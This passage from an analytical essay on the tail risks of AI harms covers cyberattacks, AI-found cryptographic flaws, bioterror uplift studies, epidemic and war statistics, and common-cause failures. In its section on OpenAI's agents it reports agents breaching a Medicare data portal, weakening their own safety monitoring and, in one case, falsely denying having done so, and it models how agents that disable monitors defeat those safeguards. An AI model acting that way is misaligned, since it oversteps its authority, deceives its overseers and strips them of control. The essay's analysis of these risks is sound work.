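jobs' worth of time. The wait is one job at 50% and nine jobs at 90%. Rapid7, another security firm, handled 41% more incidents in October than a year before. If a team that was busy 70% of the time took on that much extra work, it would be busy almost 99% of the time, and the average wait would rise from about 2 jobs to about 76. Real firms have several teams and refuse clients long before then, but a firm that nobody will help is no better off than one at the back of a long queue.

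An intruder who stays in a network longer can steal more and reach more machines. More attacks can therefore make each attack larger, even if the attackers are no more skilled. In the insurance formula for total harm, the sizes Z then depend on the number of events N, so an insurer can't estimate the two separately. If the extra time also lets intruders break into the victim's suppliers and customers, the reproduction number rises too.

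The autumn of 2026 provides good evidence that attacks have become more common, but only weak evidence that they have become larger. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Satter that low-level intrusions had risen sharply while the number of severe incidents stayed level. Two other firms, Sophos and Huntress, had no more incidents than a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23% more hours, so each of its cases may have taken more work. Responders who are short of time will also take the worst cases first, which protects against the largest losses. Attackers have limited time too. When one American firm agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait.

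### One flaw behind many targets

Attackers usually have to break into organisations one at a time, which limits the size of an attack, but less so when many organisations share a flaw. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so every system that uses the affected methods has always had them. The companies did not name the methods or explain how they had found the flaws. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government published to withstand quantum computers, do not have the same weaknesses.

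US security agencies had already warned on 2 December that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems in current use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move to the new standards. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Both views can be right, because a weakness can greatly reduce the resources an attack needs and still leave it impractical.

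AI had advanced quickly in this field. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a reduced version of a common cipher, which affected no system in production. Five months later, AI had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using.

A company can usually repair faulty software with an update, but a mathematical weakness forces everyone to replace the method. The possible damage depends on whether attackers rediscover the weakness before users have switched. Suppose an attacker would take two years on average to find it, with the same chance each month. An organisation that moves to the new standards in seven months has about a 25% chance of being exposed, while one that takes five years has about a 92% chance. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving in the first half of 2027. Hospitals,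 small firms and makers of long-lived equipment may take much longer. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could do the same.

If the weaknesses affect encryption, even a late discovery could do harm, because spies may have recorded messages that they could then read. The harm also depends on the cost of attacking each target. If breaking one key takes a million dollars of computing, attackers will choose banks and governments, but at a dollar they could attack everyone. In the worst case, very many organisations would lose money and secrets at once, and people would be unable to trust software updates or payments for some time. This would be a very large intermediate outcome, but people could end it by changing the cryptography if enough of the economy was still working.

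### Why contagious weapons are different

A contagious disease can spread far beyond the reach of a bomb because its victims pass it on. The attacker's skill and money affect whether an epidemic starts. But if each case causes more than one other on average, the death toll depends on the disease, the population and the response, and hardly at all on the attacker's budget. A lone attacker could therefore start an epidemic as large as one started by a state.

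So far very few people have had both the skill and the wish to start an epidemic. The main worry about AI is that it could give the skill to more of those who have the wish. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates this risk from attackers who act alone. It assumes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year.

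Dividing 12,000 by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The extra harm in this estimate comes from more frequent epidemics of this size. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would rise from 1.5% to almost 10%. AI could also make an epidemic larger by helping someone create a disease worse than any in nature. This would take far more skill than copying a known disease, and there is much less evidence about it.

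### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

Two trials published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little experience in biology difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, evidently because the novices did not know how to use them well.

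In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked without a teacher on basic tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, and a randomly chosen half could use the leading models with some safety filters off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

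These percentages represent only four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI being either a large hindrance or a considerable help. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide margin of error. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing.

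*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that many of the novices had failed at a planning step, often after the models gave them wrong advice. Many people had instead taken the result as evidence for *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed the planning step, but only 29 had gone on to work from a plan that could succeed. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, so the manual work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

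This reanalysis makes the trial a poor guide to current systems, but it would take a new trial to show that they would have led to more successes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that attackers' inexperience was never a good defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Automation could reduce the need for skill further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments from requests in ordinary language. People still built it, stocked it and dealt with some of the equipment failures, and nobody has shown that it would let a novice do dangerous work.

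All these trials studied novices. AI's help may be more dangerous when it goes to someone who has years of training but lacks one piece of expertise. There are far fewer such people, but each starts much closer to success.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when the researchers ran the test in April 2025.

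The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The lower forecast depends on the protections working, but in Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of the participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, so the protections of 2025 were not good enough. Checks on DNA orders are a useful second barrier because they do not depend on the models' behaviour.

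In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tested the forecasters by asking 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's outcome before they knew it. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, but 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After hearing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

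The change is small because the forecasters see novices' skill as only one part of the risk. When asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they roughly doubled their forecast of an outbreak. They also expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, which looks low if bad advice caused many of the failures. Forecasters in the first study underestimated how well AI would do in a written test, and those in the second overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so neither study provides a firm number.

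These forecasts give the chance that an epidemic passes 100,000 deaths. They do not show how far past it the epidemic would go.

### The record of epidemics and terrorist attacks

Historical records provide some evidence about the sizes of epidemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani and colleagues, 2021) measured epidemics since 1600 by the share of the world's population each killed per year, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) used total deaths in 72 epidemics going back to antiquity and found an exponent of about 0.6. Old records leave out many small epidemics and give uncertain figures for the large ones, but both exponents are well below 1.

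Terrorist attacks have a thinner tail. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) reports a density exponent of about 2.4, or a tail exponent of 1.4, for deadly attacks worldwide since 1968. Very deadly attacks still fit this pattern. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) gives a chance of between 11% and 35% that the four decades it covers would include an attack at least as deadly as that of 11 September 2001.

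| Harm | Tail exponent | Chance that an event in the tail is at least 100 times the tail's starting size | Expected harm from each tenfold step in size, relative to the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a terrorist attack | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0.4 times |
| Identities lost in a data breach (Maillart and Sornette) | 0.7 | 4% | 2 times |
| Share of humanity killed per year in an epidemic (Marani and colleagues) | 0.71 | 4% | 1.9 times |
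| Deaths in an epidemic (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.6 | 6% | 2.5 times |

For terrorism, each tenfold step in size adds less to the expected harm than the one before, so fairly ordinary attacks cause most of the deaths. For epidemics each step adds more, so most of the expected deaths come from the few largest. A terrorist attack that started an epidemic would belong in the last two rows of the table instead of the first. The terrorism data contain no such attack, so they can't show how likely one is.

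Spreading harm need not be all-or-nothing, since past epidemics have come in every size over several orders of magnitude, with a very heavy tail. In the simplest models, an infection with R well above 1 either dies out or reaches a large part of the population. Real outcomes are more varied because diseases differ in how easily they spread and how many of their victims they kill, some populations have had little contact with others, and people change their behaviour when they see others dying.

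If epidemics that people cause had the same tail as natural ones, the experts' forecasts could be extended to larger death tolls. With an exponent of 0.7, about 4% of epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths would reach 10 million, and 0.2% would reach 800 million, a tenth of humanity. Multiplying these shares by the experts' 1.5% gives about 0.06% a year for 10 million deaths and 0.003% for 800 million. The weak point is the assumption that a disease chosen to kill would behave like natural ones.

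### Is there an upper limit?

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve that behaves like a power law over the range of recorded death tolls but can't exceed the world's population, because a power law with no upper limit and an exponent below 1 would imply an infinite average death toll. That ceiling is too high to be reassuring, so the important question is whether something stops an epidemic long before it reaches that size.

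There are good reasons to think a biological attack would not kill everyone. People who die quickly have less time to infect others. Once an epidemic is visibly deadly, people avoid one another, and governments close borders and develop vaccines. Some populations live on remote islands or can isolate themselves. Resistance varies from person to person, so even very lethal diseases usually leave survivors. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3% of humanity. Few terrorists want to kill everyone, since most have a cause and a community they hope to benefit.

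The counterargument is that most of these limits apply to natural diseases and ordinary attackers. Evolution favours diseases that spread, not those that kill the most people, but an attacker could aim to kill as many people as possible. One attacker might also release several diseases, or release one in several places at once, leaving less time to respond. A shortage of doctors could then have the same effect as the shortage of cyber responders in October 2026, on a far larger scale. Very few people want to kill everyone, but a large increase in the number who are able to makes it more likely that one of them wants to. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that this won't happen, because nobody would be left to record an epidemic that had killed everyone.

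The historical record doesn't support a low limit on deaths from an epidemic. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and may have killed more than a tenth of all the people then alive. Medieval Europe had no vaccines and didn't know what caused the disease, but it also had few cities and slow travel. Its population eventually recovered, and its societies continued to function during the worst years. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity is therefore possible, but one that killed everybody would have to overcome distance, resistance and deliberate isolation at once. These obstacles protect much better against extinction than against a partial disaster, even a very large one. They would be weaker against an attacker with a state's resources or an AI system far more capable than any biologist, and past epidemics provide no evidence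 about either.

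## Accidents that accumulate, and accidents that happen together

AI can also do great harm by accident. Many small, independent failures can add up, or a single fault can make many systems fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

### A thousand deployments

Suppose that 1,000 organisations each use an AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about 10 systems will fail, give or take 3. The typical deviation is

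√(np(1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

where n is the number of systems and p is the chance that each one fails. The chance of 30 or more failures is about 1 in 5 million.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 systems contain the same fault, which has a 1% chance of making them all fail this year and a 99% chance of causing no failures. The average is still 10 failures, although exactly 10 can never happen.

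When systems fail independently, the total number of failures becomes more predictable, relative to its size, as the number of systems grows. If each system has a 1% chance of failing, about 10 in a thousand would fail, give or take 3. Among a million systems, about 10,000 would fail, give or take 100, so the typical deviation shrinks from about a third of the total to 1%. Similarly, road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and the total changes slowly because most crashes are unrelated. Accumulated accidents can therefore do enormous harm without any risk of a sudden jump, unless the individual losses have a tail exponent below 1, in which case the largest ones make up most of the total.

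Most real systems share some causes of failure but not all. In one case, ten AI models each serve 100 of the organisations, and each model has its own 1% chance of a fault that stops all its users. In another, every organisation uses the same AI model, and a tenth of each system's risk comes from a flaw in that model while the rest comes from local causes. Nuclear engineers call the second case the beta-factor model and use it to study backup equipment.

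| What the systems share | Average failures | Typical deviation | Chance of at least 100 failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One of ten models | 10 | 31 | 9.6% | almost 0 |
| One flaw behind a tenth of the risk | 10 | 31 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One flaw behind all the risk | 10 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

The two middle rows have the same average, the same typical deviation, and the same correlation between two systems picked at random, about 0.1. Yet with ten models, an intermediate accident happens about once a decade and a total failure practically never, while with one partly shared flaw, no outcomes fall between about 9 failures and 1,000. Predicting whether accidents will be graded therefore requires knowing which systems share which parts, as well as the correlation.

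### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using ten models instead of one limits the damage only if the models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore overlap more.

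Even unrelated models will agree if a question has one very tempting wrong answer or the answer key is mistaken, so the agreement does not have to come from the models themselves. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models on 46 hard science questions and found six that all four got wrong. The models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, but there were too few shared wrong answers to establish the cause.

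A second opinion from another model is less useful than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote.

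Figures such as 60% and 87% still overstate how often models fail together, because they leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that includes them. It takes the questions that at least one model gets wrong and calculates the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 10%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those shared failures. Then at least one is wrong on 30% of all questions and both give the same wrong answer on 6%, so the new measure is 20% instead of 60%.

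Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so any good method would have rejected them. But a suitable applicant whom one model misjudged would have had little chance elsewhere.

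A shared mistake becomes a simultaneous accident only if the systems encounter its trigger at the same time. Hospitals that use similar models will see different patients on different days, so a shared weakness in diagnosis would cause a long series of separate errors. But a date, an update or a surge in demand can affect every system within hours.

### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 added that year. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used more than 200 of these cases to identify six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional (people build a system to do harm, misuse a harmless one, or attack one), and the other three are accidents.

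| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, and it miscalculated for more than 19% of them |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge accept bad results | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspected cheating, and human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid |
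| Integration harm | The system works as designed but does harm where people use it | Amazon's search engine ranked products with false claims about vaccines above accurate ones |

The first two examples are small common-cause failures. One error in the Arkansas algorithm affected many patients at once, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas because of the English test. Human caseworkers may also make mistakes, but they would not all make the same ones. A failure of this kind can appear in the database as one incident, just as a chatbot's insult to a single user does, so the number of incidents doesn't reliably show how many people were harmed.

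The Carnegie Mellon study *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Only nine involved physical harm, five of them deaths. Impersonation was the most common harm, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation with 95. Malicious use played a part in 198 incidents, and hallucinations, or false statements by the AI, in 56. Accidents are thus a minority of what people report about generative AI, although they were the largest group in Hoffmann's wider sample, which includes older systems such as driver assistance and facial recognition.

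These counts may be too high or too low. Journalists supply most of the reports and prefer striking stories, so deepfakes of celebrities get more attention than a faulty scheduling program. Companies have little reason to publish problems they discover internally, and employees may hide their use of AI. Both databases behind the Carnegie Mellon study define an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that build up over years. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed that harm had occurred. For example, they treated a chatbot's advice to have a dog put down as mistaken.

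Trends are even harder to interpret because nobody knows how much people use AI. If use grew tenfold while each use became half as likely to cause an incident, the number of incidents would rise fivefold and AI would appear to be getting more dangerous. The aviation and nuclear industries avoid this problem by counting accidents per flight or per reactor.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the best-known case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called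 its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Calculating a failure rate from the 19 cases would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. The three-month delay may matter more than the damage, because copies of one model work for many customers, and a failure at one customer can warn the others only if they hear about it.

On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" persistence with a task, but had no satisfying explanation.

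In a common-cause failure, a system and its safeguard fail together for the same reason. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the two are independent, a failure gets through in 1 task in 10,000. But if the agent also disables the monitor in a tenth of the cases where it goes wrong, a failure gets through in about 1 task in 900. Adding a second monitor that the agent can disable in the same way would reduce that rate only slightly.

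### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, seven large organisations suffered technical failures within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), dates the first, at Microsoft, to 11 November, although Microsoft gives the 12th. On the 13th, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had failures on the 16th, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures on the 17th. The companies and the government found no evidence that the outages had a common cause or that any was caused by an attack.

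A cluster like this can happen by chance. If outages on this scale made the news twice a week on average, a week with seven or more would occur in about one year in five. The true average is unknown, and reporters probably paid more attention to small failures, such as trouble signing in to Marriott's website, after two large ones had happened.

The Microsoft outage was itself a common-cause failure. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the servers that connect users to their email contained a hidden defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions then coincided: some servers were out of use for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North America was at its daily peak. As servers failed, the system automatically redirected their traffic to those still working, which increased the load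 on them. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding at the worst point. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the defect had been there since July and the outage affected users in 74 countries.

Insurers expect to pay little for it. Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, collected three estimates.

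| Source of the estimate | Insured loss worldwide |
|---|---|
| CyberCube, a risk analysis firm | Probably under $100 million, at most about $350 million |
| Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency | $300 million to $500 million |
| Acrisure, an insurance broker | $700 million |

The total loss was probably larger. Many policies do not cover an accidental failure at an outside supplier, and those that do usually start paying only after 8 to 12 hours. Most customers lost working time, which is hard to claim for, and many found other ways to communicate. An outage that stops most of the world's offices from using email for a day can therefore cause only a modest loss if the telephones still work.

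Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The link between AI and the week's events is indirect, and it is clearest at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some of the agency's systems had failed to restart after it repaired PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI in October. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. On the day of the NSA's outage, the US cybersecurity agency urged organisations to patch a flaw in Java, another very common programming language, that the start-up Calif had found with the help of AI.

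Hurried repairs can make independent accidents happen together. Every update has some chance of breaking something, but organisations normally install updates at different times, so the failures are spread over the year. An urgent warning about a security flaw makes thousands of organisations change their systems in the same few days, with less time for testing. Waiting would reduce this risk but give attackers longer to use the flaw.

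### Nuclear accidents and dragon kings

The record of AI accidents is still too short to show how often very large ones happen, but nuclear power has a record of almost seventy years. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the damage from each in dollars, counting every death as $6 million. The damage since 1980 follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused almost 60% of the total damage from all 174 accidents.

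They also looked for *dragon kings*, extreme events too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. For this they used the amount of radiation released, R, in terabecquerels, and a magnitude

M = log₁₀(20R)

so that each whole step means ten times as much radiation. The curve that fits smaller releases implies that about a quarter of the accidents that pass magnitude 5 should also pass 7. Four accidents passed 5 (Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), and all four came out between 7 and 8. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point one failure leads to another until nobody can control the accident.

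The evidence for a separate class of accident is suggestive but thin. The test used only 15 releases, and if there were no separate class, an improvement in fit this large would still occur about 4% of the time. The figure is about 10% for damage in dollars. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but its tests are weak with so few events. An accident can also be a dragon king in radiation without being one in harm. Three Mile Island is in the group of four, but it did far less damage than Chernobyl or Fukushima.

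Fukushima shows how an accident can get beyond the operators' control. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, which were low down on the same site. Without power the operators could not cool the reactors, and three of them melted down. An analyst could not have learned anything about this combination from a small leak or a broken pump at another plant.

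Extrapolating from small AI accidents to large ones works if the accidents have a plain heavy tail, but underestimates the large ones if they include dragon kings, as it does at the upper edge in Watts's model. Wheatley and colleagues modelled dragon kings by using an exponent of 0.4 for accidents that cost more than $1.1 billion. With that exponent, an accident above $1.1 billion has about a 16% chance of exceeding $100 billion, compared with 8% if the exponent stays at 0.55. The error could be much greater for AI, because nobody has yet seen an accident in the range where a second process might take over. Underestimating large accidents in this way is a version of what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

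Progress in reducing small accidents can also mislead. The number of nuclear accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Over the same period, the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the lower median, and the heavier tail depends on very few disasters. Still, someone in 2010 who judged the industry by its typical accident would have seen only improvement. Similarly, a fall in chatbot errors would be weak evidence that a large AI accident had become less likely.

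### Are large accidents inevitable, or do industries learn?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, which he called interactive complexity, and a failure spreads before anyone can intervene, which he called tight coupling. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed, and they then reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

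The Microsoft outage fits this description closely. The conditions that triggered it were all normal, and the automatic rerouting meant to keep the service running spread the load to servers with the same defect. AI agents that pass work to one another would be even more complex, and they can act faster than their supervisors can read.

The opposing view is that industries learn from accidents, and aviation provides the best evidence for it. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that between 1968 and 1977, a passenger boarding a flight somewhere in the world had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack. Between 2018 and 2022 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower. Perrow had classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems, so this record counts against the strongest form of his theory, but it does not refute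 a weaker form in which accidents become rare without ever disappearing.

Airlines have had unusually good conditions for learning from accidents. An accident can kill only the people on board and those nearby. The deadliest, a collision between two airliners on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Flight recorders usually survive, independent investigators publish what they find, and regulators can order the same repair for every aircraft of a type. Pilots can report their own mistakes with some protection from punishment, so the industry also learns from near misses.

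Even so, aviation has had common-cause failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, because software forced their noses down after a single sensor gave false readings. Every 737 MAX had that software, but it was dangerous only when a sensor failed, which happened to one aircraft at a time. Regulators grounded the fleet of nearly 400 after the second crash. If a particular date had triggered the fault instead, all the aircraft in the air could have crashed on the same day.

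Nuclear power suggests that both views can be right about accidents of different sizes. Operators learned from Three Mile Island and built simulators of their control rooms, and ordinary accidents became rarer and less expensive. Disasters are too few and too different from one another for operators to learn as much from them. Learning also requires enough time between accidents, which AI developers may not have if progress is fast.

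Unlike airlines, AI developers can send a repair to every copy of a model within hours, but a bad update can spread just as quickly. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million computers, although the company withdrew it in less than 90 minutes. Sending each update to 1% of customers first would make many such failures much smaller. Among 1,000 deployments, 10 would fail instead of all of them. This works only if the fault appears early. A defect in Microsoft's servers, for example, was there for about four months before a particular combination of maintenance and traffic triggered it.

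## Conflict among several powers armed with AI

Some people find a world with several comparable AI powers less alarming than a world with one dominant power. If a single government or company had by far the strongest AI, one bad decision could settle everyone's future. If several have AI of similar strength, none can subdue all the others, so a country that loses a dispute may lose territory, money or lives but usually survives. Disputes also recur, and those that became wars have caused anywhere from a thousand battle deaths to more than 16 million. On this view, competition among AI powers could do great harm, but the harm would vary in scale and would not settle everyone's future.

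The argument is based on past wars, so it holds only if AI leaves their pattern roughly unchanged and the powers stay comparable.

### The sizes of past wars

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars between 1820 and 1945 and argued that their sizes follow a power law and that they begin at random times, at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a test that Clauset first published in 2018 of both claims. The test covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and measures their size in battle deaths, which leave out most civilians. A new war began about every two years, and the timing was consistent with chance. Above 7,061 deaths, the sizes fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53.

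The chance that a war is ten times larger follows from the exponent:

P(at least 10x deaths) / P(at least x deaths) = 10^(−0.53) ≈ 0.30

About 30% of the wars that reach a given size in the tail therefore reach ten times that size. Clauset puts the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) at 43% per century, if the underlying risk has not changed since 1823. The chance of one with 166 million would then be

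1 − (1 − 0.43)^0.30 ≈ 0.15

or 15% per century. This is an extrapolation from very little evidence, because the Second World War is the only war of its size in the data.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb found a tail exponent of about 0.67, so about 22% of conflicts that reach a given size in the tail grow to at least ten times that size. Old death tolls are very uncertain (estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million), but the exponent barely changed when they used the low or the high estimates.

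Cirillo and Taleb also fitted a curve to war deaths that limits the toll to the world's population, as they later did for epidemics. They scaled past death tolls up to today's population and looked at conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale. These conflicts average about 18 million deaths in the record but about 37 million on the fitted curve, which includes the largest possible wars, too rare to have happened yet. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of humanity over several decades, if the old figures are right.

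Large wars have been less common since 1945. This could be due to chance, although many scholars believe that the risk has fallen. Clauset counted five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths that began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. In simulations with a constant risk, 62% of histories contained a period at least as quiet as this one. The quiet would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states had used force less often since the end of the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly once they began. Any new war therefore still has a small chance of growing larger than either world war.

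These data include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If such wars nearly always ended in almost total destruction, the distribution would have a second peak beyond the recorded range, but the data would look the same.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) used yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars mostly become large by escalating, rather than by starting with very intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year, a war has about a 10% chance of becoming at least twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly, while decreases of the same size are about as common. Very large civil wars tend to calm down, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits and money. Wars between states showed no such tendency at any size, although the data included only 22. Most of these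 stayed small because the escalation happened to stop.

### What AI could change

AI could speed up decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had 13 days to find out what was happening and reach a bargain. If AI systems plan and order attacks within minutes, fighting can grow much further before anyone has time to negotiate. Suppose that fighting doubles in each round of decisions and has a 31% chance of stopping in each round. By the formula used earlier for chains of failures that defenders can stop, the tail exponent is

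ln(1/0.69)/ln(2) ≈ 0.54

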